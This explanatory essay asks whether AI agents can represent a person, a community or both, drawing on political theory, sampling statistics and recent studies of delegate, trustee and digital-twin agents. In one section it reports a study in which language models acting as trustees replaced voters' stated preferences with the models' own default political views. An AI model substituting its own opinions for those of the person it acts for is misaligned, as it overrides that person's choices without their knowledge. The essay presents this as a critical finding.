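# Can an AI agent represent a person, a community, or both?

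## What does it mean to call an AI agent representative?

An AI representative is a software agent that speaks, votes or negotiates in place of people who are absent. Most current proposals build it on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives, which lets it fill in a questionnaire, hold a conversation or argue a case. The model becomes an agent when the software around it lets it take actions such as reading documents, keeping notes, sending messages or casting a ballot. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes giving every citizen an agent that would read each piece of proposed legislation and vote on it as its owner would prefer. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) also begins with agents for single citizens, then connects the agents of a party's members into one agent for the whole party, and notes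 that this extension "changes the representation problem". A personal agent speaks or acts for one identified person, while a community agent speaks or acts for a group as a group, and an agent that is good at one of these jobs can be useless at the other.

A language model doesn't represent anyone in particular until a developer adapts it. To adapt it to one person, a developer may interview her at length and place the transcript before each question the model has to answer, or do the same with her answers to earlier surveys. The agent may also store her messages and past decisions and look up the relevant ones when a new question arrives. Some developers also fine-tune the model, which means changing its internal settings by training it further on examples of what the person has said. A digital twin is a language model that has detailed data about one real person and is tasked with answering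 as that person would.

Fitting a model to a group usually takes less than fitting it to an individual. The developer may just describe someone at the top of the prompt, such as a 52-year-old woman on a middle income who votes for a particular party, and the model answers in character. A model given only group traits like these is a demographic persona. It speaks in the first person, although it has no information about any particular individual. A developer can also train the model on survey distributions, so that its answers to a repeated question split in roughly the same proportions as those of the real people surveyed.

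An invented example helps distinguish the possibilities. A tenants' association of 100 members has to vote on renovating its building. Some members own their flats and others rent.

| | In favour | Against | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 36 | 9 | 45 |
| Renters | 22 | 33 | 55 |
| All members | 58 | 42 | 100 |

A vendor could truthfully describe each of three different agents as "representative". The first answers "in favour", which matches the majority of the association and an even larger majority of the owners (80 per cent), but is wrong for 33 of the 55 renters and for Ana, who is one of the nine owners against. The second reports "58 per cent in favour", which is exactly right as a one-number description of the group but can't be used to cast Ana's vote, because the ballot offers only yes or no. The third knows Ana well and would vote against, which is right for her but a poor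 account of what the association thinks.

### Pitkin's four views, and the two that remain

Political theorists were debating what representation means long before anyone applied the word to software. A common starting point is Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), whose basic definition of "to represent" is to make present again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes the four "views" of representation she drew from ordinary uses of the word, and the standard each gives for judging a representative.

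The formalistic view concerns the arrangements around the representative. One half of it is authorisation, the process by which someone gains the right to speak for another. The other half is accountability, which covers the power of the represented to punish a representative and the representative's responsiveness to them. Oddly, this view supplies no standard of conduct at all. Suppose that Ana signs a form that appoints an agent to vote for her and lets her dismiss it whenever she likes. She then has a representative in the formalistic sense, even if the agent votes the wrong way on every motion. (Who could sign such a form for the whole association is a harder matter.)

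In descriptive representation, the representative resembles the people it represents in appearance, interests or experiences, and the test is how accurate the likeness is. Symbolic representation depends on what the representative means to people, and the test is whether they accept it. A flag represents a country because its citizens see it that way. Residents might increasingly accept an agent with a friendly name and a face on the noticeboard as the voice of their building, even if it remained a poor likeness of them.

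Substantive representation, the last of the four, means acting on behalf of others, and it is judged by whether the outcomes serve their best interests. Some theorists measure those interests by the preferences people express, while others want a more objective measure. This disagreement resembles the old one over whether a representative should be a delegate, who does what the represented person would choose, or a trustee, who does what he or she judges best for that person.

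Pitkin groups descriptive and symbolic views of representation under the heading "Standing For", and gives "Acting For" and the formalistic views separate treatment. For AI agents, the formalistic views can be grouped with acting for. Acting for is conduct on behalf of someone, as when a lawyer or a deputy speaks, and the formalistic conditions settle whether the lawyer has the right to speak and whether the client can dismiss her. Standing for, in the sense that matters most here, is resemblance, as when a sample stands for a population. Symbolic acceptance may decide whether people tolerate an agent, but it is not evidence that the agent resembles them or acts well on their behalf.

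Resembling Ana is neither necessary nor sufficient for acting on her behalf. A lawyer may share none of her traits or opinions and still act for her very well. One of the other eight owners against the renovation may resemble her in every respect that the association records, but he has no right to fill in her ballot.

Fossen (2019), in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, accepts that there are two senses here but finds Pitkin's names for them unfortunate. German has separate verbs, *vertreten* for acting on someone's behalf and *darstellen* for portraying. Portraying has three parts, because a picture shows something *as* something, while Pitkin's term "standing for" suggests only two. For example, the figure of 58 per cent portrays the association as one body of equal voters, while the equally accurate "80 per cent of owners, 40 per cent of renters" portrays it as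 two camps with opposed majorities. Anyone who claims that an agent resembles a community has therefore chosen what to show the community as, and others can dispute that choice even when they accept the numbers.

### What a representative sample is

Statisticians also use the word "representative", and its meaning is just as unsettled in their field. Its history there starts in the 1890s, when the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær urged his colleagues to study part of a population instead of the whole. In *Sample representation in the social sciences*, Zhao (2020) finds two ideas of a good sample in Kiær's work. The sample should come from a rational procedure that leaves no room for personal bias, and it should be a miniature of the population. Kiær wanted both, but a fair draw can produce a sample that doesn't resemble the population.

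In 1979 and 1980, William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four papers on what people mean by "representative sampling". *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) lists six uses from the early papers, while *Statistics and language*, a chapter of an online textbook, counts nine across all four. The six are enough to show the problem with the term, and the tenants' association provides an example of each.

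Sometimes "representative" is only praise. For example, a newsletter might include the claim that "our agent is representative of the tenants" without giving any grounds, so readers have nothing to check. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compare this use to the emperor's new clothes, and they also found it in the recent machine-learning literature. In another sense, the word means that the selection favoured no one, as when the secretary pulls ten names from a hat. This describes only how the names were chosen. In about 37 per cent of such draws, the ten names will include none of the nine owners against, so Ana's position will be missing by chance.

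A miniature is a sample with the same proportions as the population. Nine owners and eleven renters make an exact miniature of the association by tenure. But an exact miniature by both tenure and vote would need all 100 members, because the group sizes of 36, 9, 22 and 33 have no common divisor greater than 1. Matching on several attributes is also hard in practice, even when the match need not be exact. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite an attempt to balance the demographics of ImageNet, a collection of images for training computer vision, which could handle only one attribute at a time because combinations such as race and gender left too few images in each group.

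Other writers use "representative" to mean a typical case. This meaning is the most likely to mislead anyone who wants a single agent to embody a group. Most members rent and most are in favour, but only 22 of the 100 are renters in favour. A demographic persona built from the most common value of each trait can therefore describe a minority.

Coverage means including someone from each relevant part of the population, in whatever numbers. A committee with one owner in favour of a motion, one owner against it and one renter of each opinion covers the whole association. It gives Ana's position a quarter of the seats and splits two to two on the motion, even though the members would pass it. In the remaining use, "representative" is a placeholder, as when a scientist writes "representative sample" and specifies the method later.

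Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard add another use of "representative" from the AI literature, which they call "copycat", meaning synthetic data made to be representative of a target population. A community agent fitted to survey distributions is representative in this sense. It contains no members of the association but is meant to produce answers that look as though it did.

Statisticians still disagree about whether representativeness belongs to the procedure or to the result. Jerzy Neyman's 1934 paper convinced most of them that it belongs to the procedure. Random selection lets researchers calculate how often an estimate will be wrong, whatever the population is like, whereas deliberately matching a sample to the population depends on assumptions that are rarely true or rarely known to be true. Zhao argues that, for the social sciences, a representative sample is one that is balanced on all relevant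 features, however it was chosen. A random procedure guarantees nothing about any single sample, and survey researchers who use one still check who took part and correct for imbalances. In the National Comorbidity Survey, a large American study of mental illness, men made up 47.5 per cent of the core sample but 49.1 per cent of the population, so the researchers gave the men's answers more weight.

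I think the dispute would probably matter less for AI agents than it sounds if developers didn't sometimes use the prestige of random sampling to make their claims seem more credible.

A language model's training text is not a random sample of the tenants in one building, so the way the text was collected is no evidence that an agent represents them. The only remaining evidence is a comparison of the agent's answers with those of real tenants, and it applies only to the questions compared. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) makes the general point that a sample can be representative on one parameter and not on another. An agent that accurately reproduces how tenants are split over a renovation may be far off on their views about noise or pets.

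### How the two senses run together

Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, call "representative" a suitcase word, Marvin Minsky's term for a word that packs several meanings together. Their history of the concept shows how easily an argument shifts from one meaning to another, and their best example is George Gallup.

In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* collected 2.4 million replies to its election poll and forecast that Alfred Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt with 57 per cent of the vote. Roosevelt won with 62 per cent. Gallup rightly concluded that the make-up of a sample matters more than its size. But to sell his own polls to the public, he wrote of miniature electorates, "sampling referenda" and restoring the voice of the common man, as if resembling the public gave his respondents the authority to speak for it. No voter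 had given them that authority, and as Chasalow and Levy point out, the polls also served businesses, newspapers and parties. The resemblance itself was doubtful, since the early polls seem to have undersampled African Americans, immigrants, women and poorer people, partly because they did not fit the pollsters' idea of a likely voter.

The shift can also go the other way, as it did with American crop statistics. In 1862 the *American Agriculturist* asked its readers in every town to pick a man of good judgement to report on the local harvest, and the new Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. These reporters spoke for their neighbours, and were chosen because they were better informed and more public-spirited than the rest. In the 1920s, after problems with accuracy, the department asked farmers to report only on their own farms. Chasalow and Levy describe this as a change from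 spokespeople to examples. It now mattered whether the reporting farmers resembled other farmers, which it hadn't before, and the department eventually turned to probability sampling. The government got a better picture of the countryside, but farmers lost a standing relationship with the people who collected the figures.

Likeness still has value in politics, and Chasalow and Levy give two reasons for wanting it. People who share an experience may be better advocates for others who have had it, and they may know things that outsiders miss. But sometimes a group needs expertise that its own members lack, such as a lawyer's. On balance, likeness seems to be a good reason to choose a particular representative but a bad substitute for making a choice. Chasalow and Levy conclude that "representative" is a word that "can rarely stand alone", and that a claim to be representative has to specify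 of whom and in what way.

The same ambiguity appears in research on AI representatives. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) defines representation, much as Pitkin did, as making an absent individual's preferences present through a proxy. It then requires the agent to behave so that the decision procedure yields an equivalent outcome when the agent takes the person's place. How demanding this requirement is depends on what counts as the outcome. Suppose Ana would have voted against the renovation, but her agent votes in favour, making the tally 59 to 41 instead of 58 to 42. The agent passes if the outcome is only whether the renovation goes ahead, but fails if the outcome includes the tally. However, the paper also lists fidelity to the individual among its requirements, and its experiment involves people seeking a shared written statement, where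 one participant's words can matter more than one vote in a hundred.

According to *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), much of the literature treats an AI representative as a delegate, scoring it by how well its output matches preferences people have expressed, such as in surveys. This tests whether the agent "stands for" a person. A high score is a reason to think the agent would vote as she would on similar questions, but it doesn't show whether she authorized the agent to vote for her.

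The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that runs surveys across 70 countries, wants a representative agent whose decisions a person could not distinguish from her own. In its evaluation, however, a model is given a demographic profile and a question, and its prediction is compared with the answers of that segment of the public. A model with a perfect score on the tenants' association would predict that 80 per cent of owners are in favour, but that prediction would not show how Ana votes.

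Questionnaires about such agents can also mix these senses of representation. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) asks people how much they trust AI representatives to represent individuals, and how important it is that agents maintain human diversity when they represent people. Trust is acceptance, which is Pitkin's standard for symbolic representation. Diversity is a property of a group, so an agent for a single person could not have it.

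### Two claims

Calling an AI agent representative can mean that it represents a person or a community. Either claim may be about whether the agent resembles them or about how it acts.

| | Standing for | Acting for |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | The agent predicts that she is against | The agent casts her vote against, with her authority |
| The association | The agent reports 58 in favour and 42 against | The agent negotiates with the builder, with the association's authority |

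The personal claim is that the agent says or does what this one person would want on a given matter. Other people's opinions are at most evidence of what that person would want, and even if all 36 owners are in favour, that does not make a vote in favour right for Ana. The community claim is that the agent conveys the group's position, or the range of positions within it. Being accurate about Ana alone is far from enough for this, and omissions also matter. For example, a report of "58 per cent in favour" omits the fact that most renters are against.

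The Collective Intelligence Project has asked for agents that represent "not only you, but your community". An agent with one vote on the renovation would have to choose between Ana, who is against it, and the association, which is in favour.

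## Which version of a person should a personal agent represent?

Even an agent that serves only Ana must decide what serving her means. What she says now may differ from what she would say if she knew more, what she would stand by after thinking it over, and what is good for her. Suppose she opposes the renovation because she believes each owner will have to pay 9,000 euros, when the real figure is 3,000. She also dislikes the committee's chairman and would admit, if pressed, that this has influenced her view. But the work would cure the damp in her bedroom that makes her asthma worse.

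| What the agent follows | Ana's vote | What could prove the agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What she says now | Against | Asking her |
| What she would say if informed | In favour, if cost is her only real objection | Showing her the quote, then asking her |
| What she would endorse on reflection | Unclear | Only her own later judgement, which the agent may have influenced |
| What serves her interests | In favour, if her health outweighs the cost | Her later health and finances, on a scale that someone has to choose |

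A delegate would vote against, because that is what Ana says she wants. A trustee might vote in favour to protect her lungs. An agent that follows her informed or reflective view is between the two, because it keeps her aims but replaces the conclusion she has drawn from them.

### What she says now

The main advantage of following Ana's stated view is that she can check what the agent reports. If it wrongly says she is in favour, she can correct it, and neither the model nor its developer has to judge what is good for her. This also respects her right to be wrong, just as a human owner who has misread the quote still gets to vote.

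*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes the case against treating such statements as the target. The paper argues that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so an agent that copies the preferences can miss those values and reasons. What people say about an experience can depend on when they are asked. People also adapt to what is available, a point the paper takes from Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, so a tenant who has lived with a broken lift for ten years may no longer ask for a working one. Some preferences depend on other people, and Ana might put up with the noise if she learned that a neighbour can't manage the stairs. She may have no preference at all on some questions, such as how to weigh warmth against money, because she has never had to decide.

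Stated views are still useful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an agent can match preferences in narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people easily trade one value against another. They are more worried about carrying preferences over from one setting to another. An agent that stored Ana's complaint about building noise in March has little basis for voting on the heating budget in June, and Lavi's proposed agent, which would vote on every piece of legislation, would constantly have to extrapolate in this way. People also answer some questions differently when a researcher asks them again, so even a perfect record of what Ana said would be a slightly unreliable guide to what she would say next time.

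### What she would say if she knew more

If the agent follows Ana's informed view, it corrects her mistake about the cost without questioning what she cares about. If she would gladly pay 3,000 euros, a vote against defeats her own purpose. But the obvious remedy is to show her the quote and ask again, so guessing her informed view is only useful when she can't get the information or has no time to absorb it. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* suggests using agents this way for policy choices that depend on private information that companies and governments can't readily share. The agent could read documents that Ana isn't allowed to see, but she couldn't check how it had interpreted them.

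Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider informed preferences only a partial solution. The approach assumes that a person has a settled set of wants, obscured by errors, that more knowledge will reveal. But people also change by drifting slowly, choosing a new way of life, or adapting to an addictive or oppressive environment, and their later wants are then no better informed than the earlier ones. An agent that optimises for Ana's current wants may end up steering what she wants. Combining the wants of her past, present and future selves would require weighting them, and it is hard to say how.

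Even an ordinary discussion raises this problem of timing. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* measured an agent's influence in simulations by how close the group's final budget came to the one the agent's simulated person wanted before the discussion. But the human participants in a later experiment changed their policy views during the process.

### What she would endorse on reflection

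People disown some of their own wants. Ana might be embarrassed to find that her dislike of the chairman had decided her vote, and might prefer an agent that discounted that dislike. Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of "extrapolated volition" goes much further, appealing to the values people would hold if they were better informed and more rational and had more time to deliberate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that it is far from clear how to turn such an abstract principle into a working system. It is also hard to see what could prove the agent wrong, because if Ana objects to its vote, the developer can always answer that she hasn't reflected enough.

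Asking people whether they endorse their own agent doesn't avoid this problem. For *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) recruited 12 people in the UK to help build agents that would express their preferences about home energy. A language model wrote a description of each person from a survey. The person then corrected the description and tried out the agent during an interview. Afterwards, the person and the agent separately answered questions about five scenarios, such as charging an electric car and accepting power interruptions.

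Most participants came to feel that their agent represented them well, and some felt that it expressed their preferences better than they could. But when the agents' answers were compared with the participants' own, agreement was mixed, and the agents were more alike, more decisive and more abstract than the people. Fell calls participation a potential "overtrust engine", because helping to build an agent makes people trust it while hiding where it goes wrong. A study of 12 people can't show how common this is, but it is plausible here because few people have settled views on electricity tariffs, so a fluent description of their preferences may create preferences that it should only record.

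### What is good for her

Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, given on 3 November 1774 just after the city elected him to Parliament, is the classic defence of a representative who uses his own judgement. His colleague had spoken in favour of making voters' instructions binding. Burke agreed that voters' wishes should have great weight and that a member should always put their interest before his own. But he told them that "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment", and that he would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion. He argued that legislation is a matter of judgement rather than will. Under binding instructions, the decision comes before the discussion, and the people who make it may be three hundred miles from those who hear the arguments.

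This argument is strong for some personal agents and weak for others. An agent that negotiates with the builder on Ana's behalf will hear offers she couldn't have foreseen, and strict instructions might make it refuse a deal she would have loved. An agent that only fills in a yes-or-no ballot doesn't take part in any discussion, so Burke's reason for letting it depart from her instructions mostly doesn't apply.

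Burke's trustee also has the wrong loyalty for a personal agent. Burke told his voters that Parliament was the assembly of one nation with one interest, and that a member should not advance a local interest plainly opposed to the good of everyone else. By that standard, Ana's agent should consider what is best for the whole building, and might vote for a renovation that harmed her. A trustee for one person could still use its own judgement, as Burke argued, but would have to use it for that person's benefit.

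People may disagree with the trustee who represents them. According to an editor's note to *Mr. Edmund Burke's Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, Burke acted against his constituents' wishes and may well have been right. They were so discontented that he withdrew from the 1780 election and took a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham, so Bristol was at least rid of him. Burke had also described his conscience as a trust from Providence, for whose abuse he was "deeply answerable". A language model's opinions come from its training and have no comparable backing, and Ana has no easy way to find out what they are before the model votes.

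Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest an alternative to both obeying Ana and overruling her. They would hold a general-purpose agent to the standard of a good assistant, who doesn't assume they know for certain what a person wants, understands the values behind those wants, and respects other people's values too. When a choice is hard, a good assistant helps the person decide but stays neutral on which option is best. This works well if the agent can talk to Ana, because it can send her the correct quote. It is less useful if she is out of reach and voting closes tonight, because the agent would have to abstain to stay neutral.

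### Testing an agent by its effect on the outcome

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, expresses its requirement of an equivalent outcome as a formula.

Each participant has preferences over the possible outcomes and a behaviour, meaning how likely they are to say or do each thing in a given situation. A decision mechanism, such as a vote or a mediated discussion, uses what everyone says or does to produce the next stage, until there is a final outcome. A representative is a model that speaks or acts in a participant's place at one or more stages.

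The strictest requirement would be a clone, which behaves exactly as the person would, with the same probabilities, in every situation. The researchers consider this too strong as a test, because an agent may differ from its person in ways that have no effect on the result, such as style. They also consider a comparison of individual responses too weak, since small errors can build up over several rounds. They therefore compare the payoffs that participants can expect at the end, where a payoff is a number for how much a participant gains from an outcome:

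$$\text{Representativity}(\pi^*,\tilde{\pi})=\max_{\tau\in\mathcal{T},\,Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathcal{L}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim f(\pi^*,\tau)}\,Q(\omega),\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim f(\tilde{\pi},\tau)}\,Q(\omega)\Big)$$

Here π* is the behaviour of the real group, and π̃ is the behaviour of the same group with one or more agents in it. τ is the mechanism, and f gives the probability of each outcome ω that the mechanism can produce. Q assigns payoffs to the outcomes, 𝔼 is the average payoff under those probabilities, and 𝓛 measures the gap between the averages for π* and π̃. The "max" means the score is the largest gap across a class of mechanisms (𝒯) and a class of payoffs (𝒬). A lower score is better, despite the name "representativity", and zero means the agents are equivalent to the people.

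The maximum matters a great deal for someone like Ana, whose vote can't change the result under simple majority rule. In this example, the other 99 votes are fixed at 58 in favour and 41 against, and the payoff is 1 if the renovation goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't.

| Mechanism | Ana votes against | Her agent votes in favour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | 0 |
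| The chairman draws one ballot at random and follows it | 58% chance of going ahead | 59% chance | 0.01 |
| The motion needs 59 votes | Fails | Goes ahead | 1 |

If the class contains only simple majority, the agent gets a perfect score of zero. If it also contains the 59-vote rule, the score is 1, the worst possible. The definition can therefore detect an agent that always misvotes only if whoever applies it includes a mechanism in which Ana's vote changes the outcome or a payoff that depends on the tally. Including every mechanism would make the test too strict, because an agent could fail for correcting Ana's spelling if one of the mechanisms reacted to it.

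The experiment used data from a study in which people in the UK looked for common ground on political questions. In each episode, three to five people wrote their opinions on a question, such as whether to tax wealth above £10 million. A language model acting as mediator turned these into a draft statement, each person wrote a critique of the draft, and the mediator revised it. The data covered 1,662 episodes and 2,290 participants. The researchers fine-tuned two models to write the critiques, one with 1 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and one with 30 billion. They trained the models on 1,332 episodes and tested them on the other 330, which involved different people and questions.

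Each agent received what its person had already written about the question under discussion, along with that person's opinions and critiques on other questions. Agents that received demographic details instead of those other opinions and critiques did much worse, and adding demographics to the full set made almost no difference. In one example, a participant supported a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger fine-tuned agent repeated that concern, while the smaller one only agreed with the draft and praised its nuance.

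When fine-tuned agents wrote people's critiques for them, those people's payoffs from the revised statements fell little or not at all. The payoffs fell significantly when models without fine-tuning wrote the critiques. However, the payoffs were another language model's predictions of how much each person would agree with a statement, so no participant judged a statement that an agent had influenced.

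A larger model also compared each new statement with the one based on the real critiques. Replacing a single critique made little difference, whichever agent wrote it. Even the small model without fine-tuning scored only 13 per cent below the ceiling, compared with 30 per cent when agents replaced the whole group. The researchers think this is because the mediator tends to disregard outlier critiques.

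This test is weakest for an outlier such as Ana. If the mediator ignores dissenters, replacing one with a bad agent barely changes the result. The formula guards against this by taking the worst case, but the experiment used one mediator and one payoff model, and averaged the gaps. The experiment is good evidence that fine-tuned agents can replace people in the critique stage of this procedure, but much weaker evidence that they would represent an unusual person in a procedure where her words affected the result. The researchers intend the agents for simulations that help improve decision procedures, and don't advocate replacing people with them in real decisions.

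### When a language model acts as trustee

The outcome test suits an agent acting as a delegate. It measures how far the agent's result is from the one Ana would have reached herself, so an agent would also score badly for getting her a better deal than she could have got. *From Delegates to Trustees*, from researchers at MIT, directly compares the delegate and trustee roles.

No real voters took part. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, generated 100 profiles of imaginary Americans with varied backgrounds. Four models then voted on behalf of each profile. Some of the proposals were contested, such as raising the minimum wage or increasing immigration. Others concerned five topics on which experts largely agree, including vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food. As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the person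 would be after a "yes" and after a "no", on a scale from 0 to 100, for each of six five-year periods. The researchers combined the six estimates like this:

$$U_{\text{yes}}(\alpha)=\sum_{t=0}^{5}\alpha^{t}\,u_{\text{yes},t}\qquad\qquad U_{\text{no}}(\alpha)=\sum_{t=0}^{5}\alpha^{t}\,u_{\text{no},t}$$

The trustee votes "yes" if the first total is larger. The number α, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. All six periods count equally when α is 1, and later periods count less as α decreases.

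Suppose a model gives Ana a score of 20 for the first five years of a renovation, because of the cost and the dust, and 60 for each period after that. Leaving the building alone scores 50 in every period. At α = 1, "yes" wins by 320 to 300. At α = 0.5, "no" wins by about 98 to 78. The vote flips when α is slightly above 0.83, so whoever sets α can decide how Ana votes without changing the estimates.

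A simpler version took a weighted average of one short-term and one long-term estimate, α × short + (1 − α) × long. In this formula as printed, α = 1 would count only the short term, but in the results α = 1 is the long-term end for both versions, so either the formula or the results presumably have α reversed.

To find each model's default opinion, the researchers asked it about every proposal without giving it a profile. On the contested proposals, trustee votes weighted towards the long term matched that default more often than delegate votes did. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, the delegate's votes matched the default for 57 per cent of the profiles, and the trustee's for 72 per cent. The figure rose from 63 to 83 per cent with GPT-4o and, among the smaller models, from 65 to 78 per cent with Claude Haiku and from 62 to 73 per cent with GPT-4o mini. Averaged over the models, support for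 more immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent.

Some profiles moved more than others. Among Republicans, agreement with the default on contested proposals rose from 19 to nearly 62 per cent, while among Democrats it fell slightly, from 92 to 86. Agreement rose from 54 to 76 per cent for people earning under $50,000, but only from 73 to 78 for those earning over $100,000. The defaults tended to be liberal, so the people whose votes changed most were those who had initially disagreed with the model.

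The trustee's votes also moved towards the experts' view on topics where experts agree, which counts in its favour. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100, and Republican profiles' agreement with the consensus across the five topics rose from 68 to 87 per cent. GPT-4o mini was an exception, because its answers on tariffs and genetically modified food changed with the wording of the proposal.

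Every model's default already agreed with the experts on all five topics, so this gain could come from a trustee reasoning well about people's long-term welfare or simply reverting to its own opinion. Researchers would need topics where the default is wrong to tell which. Because the voters were imaginary, the experiment also can't show that a trustee's votes would be good for anyone. It does show that asking a model to consider someone's long-term interests can bring in the model's own politics. The exact percentages may not carry over to newer models, although the two larger models in the study shifted more than the smaller ones.

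### Is "digital twin" a good name?

Vendors and some academics call personalised LLMs "digital twins", which suggests that there is only one version of a person to copy. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) argues that the name is misleading. Engineers use it for a virtual model of a physical system, kept up to date by a continuous stream of data. A car dashboard that updates from sensors qualifies, but a static 3D model of the car doesn't, however precise.

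Annoni and colleagues consider three things the name could mean for a person. The least demanding meaning is that the model's output closely resembles what she would say. A stronger one requires the model to have access to the facts, memories and experiences that make her who she is, and to act as one coherent agent at work, at home and among friends. The strongest also requires the model to be conscious and have experiences like hers. They conclude that current systems don't meet even the least demanding standard. Their main evidence is a test in which researchers put ten questions to the philosopher Daniel Dennett and to a model fine-tuned on his writings. Experts on his work and readers of a philosophy blog could largely tell his answers from the model's.

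A single 2024 test of one philosopher is weak evidence for a conclusion about all current systems. Their question about which version of a person a model should reflect is harder to answer. They point out that people change, whereas a language model stays the same after training. This overstates the problem a little, because an agent that looks up Ana's latest messages can keep up with some changes, and one that interviewed her every month would come closer to the engineers' idea of a twin. But it would still miss anything she hadn't told it, such as a change of mind on the morning of the vote.

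The name can cause harm when people rely on it. Annoni and colleagues describe relatives choosing a treatment for a patient who can no longer speak. If a system imitates his voice and manner, they may defer to it even when they know something relevant about his wishes. The paper discusses "role-playing system" as a more honest name, because people understand that an actor is not the character, but it doesn't settle on a replacement.

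"Twin" is an even worse name for a trustee. An agent that votes for the renovation while Ana says she is against it may be serving her well, but it isn't behaving like her. Before she lets it vote, she needs to know that it might vote against her stated view.

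## Does the agent know the person, or only people like them?

Most owners favour the renovation, so an agent told only that Ana owns her flat would sensibly guess that she favours it too. The guess would be wrong, and if the agent gave fluent reasons for it, her neighbours might not notice that it was describing owners in general.

A closely related mistake, which statisticians call the ecological fallacy, is to infer something about individuals from facts about groups. William Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) is the classic demonstration, based on the 1930 American census. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two quantities rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Across individuals, the correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate was about +0.12, so immigrants were slightly more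 likely to be illiterate. Across states, the correlation between the foreign-born share and the illiterate share was about −0.53, which might suggest that immigrants were more literate than people born in the country. The state-level correlation was negative because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate.

Robinson's example concerns a relationship between two traits. A personal agent that votes as most owners do relies on a simpler inference, from what is common in a group to what is true of one member. That inference can often be correct. Suppose a vendor builds an agent for each of the 100 members, and each agent adopts the majority view among owners or among renters.

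| | Agents' vote | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 owners | In favour | 36 | 9 |
| 55 renters | Against | 33 | 22 |
| All members | | 69 | 31 |

These agents are right for 69 members, compared with 58 if they all voted in favour and about 50 if they tossed coins. However, they would defeat a renovation that the members would pass. The 45 owners also all have copies of the same agent, which can't distinguish Ana from the man upstairs and would do exactly as well if the vendor mixed up the owners' names.

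### Accuracy and correlation

Individual accuracy is how close an agent's answers come to those of its own person. For a yes-or-no vote, it is the share of votes the agents get right. Between-person correlation is how well the agents' answers to one question track the differences between the people they represent. It is high when people who give higher answers than others have agents that also give higher answers.

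An agent can get better at ranking people without getting closer to each person's answers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Agents with only demographic information might answer 3 for both, missing each person by one point. Agents with more personal data might answer 3 and 5, which puts the two in the right order but still misses each by one point. The right order would be enough to find the tenants who most dislike building noise, but not to cast Ana's vote, because she could be less keen than other owners and still be in favour.

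A high correlation doesn't prove that agents can tell individuals apart within a group, either. For the agents that follow the owners' or renters' majority, the correlation with the members' real votes is

$$\frac{36\times 33-9\times 22}{\sqrt{45\times 55\times 58\times 42}}\approx 0.40$$

The correlation comes entirely from the difference between owners and renters. Among the owners alone, the agents' answers don't vary, so a correlation can't be calculated. To find out whether an agent has learned anything about Ana herself, researchers need to compare it with an agent that is given only her group traits.

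### Interviews with a thousand people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, made this comparison for 1,052 American adults. They used quotas for traits such as age, sex, race, region and education to make the sample resemble the population, but only 2 per cent of participants hadn't finished high school, instead of about 11. An AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours, using a script that sociologists had written for another project. It asked for their life story, then about work, family, health, money, race and politics, and based follow-up questions on their answers. The average participant spoke about 6,500 words.

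The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and filled in a personality questionnaire. They also played five games for real money, such as deciding how much money to share with someone else, and took part in five psychology experiments. To build each agent, the researchers put one participant's whole transcript into GPT-4o's prompt and instructed the model to imitate that person. The agent then answered the same questions.

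Two weeks later, the participants repeated everything except the interview. On the General Social Survey, they gave the same answer as before 81 per cent of the time. The researchers used this figure as a ceiling, because an agent can hardly be expected to match a person's answers better than the person does. The interview-based agents matched 69 per cent of the answers, which is 85 per cent of the ceiling. Agents given only the person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 71 per cent of the ceiling, and agents given a short self-description in the participant's own words reached 70 per cent.

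In 2026 the team revised the paper under a new title, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports*, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the main model. They removed 27 survey questions so similar to something in the interview that an agent could answer them by copying. On the remaining 150 questions, GPT-4o's interview agents score 83 per cent of the ceiling instead of 85. The team also built agents from participants' survey answers, leaving out whichever answer the agent had to predict.

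| What Claude Opus 5.5 had about the person | Answers that matched the person's |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, race, party and ideology | 60% |
| A self-written paragraph | 60% |
| Other survey answers | 69% |
| Interview | 69% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 73% |
| *For comparison: random guessing* | *35%* |
| *For comparison: the person two weeks later* | *80%* |

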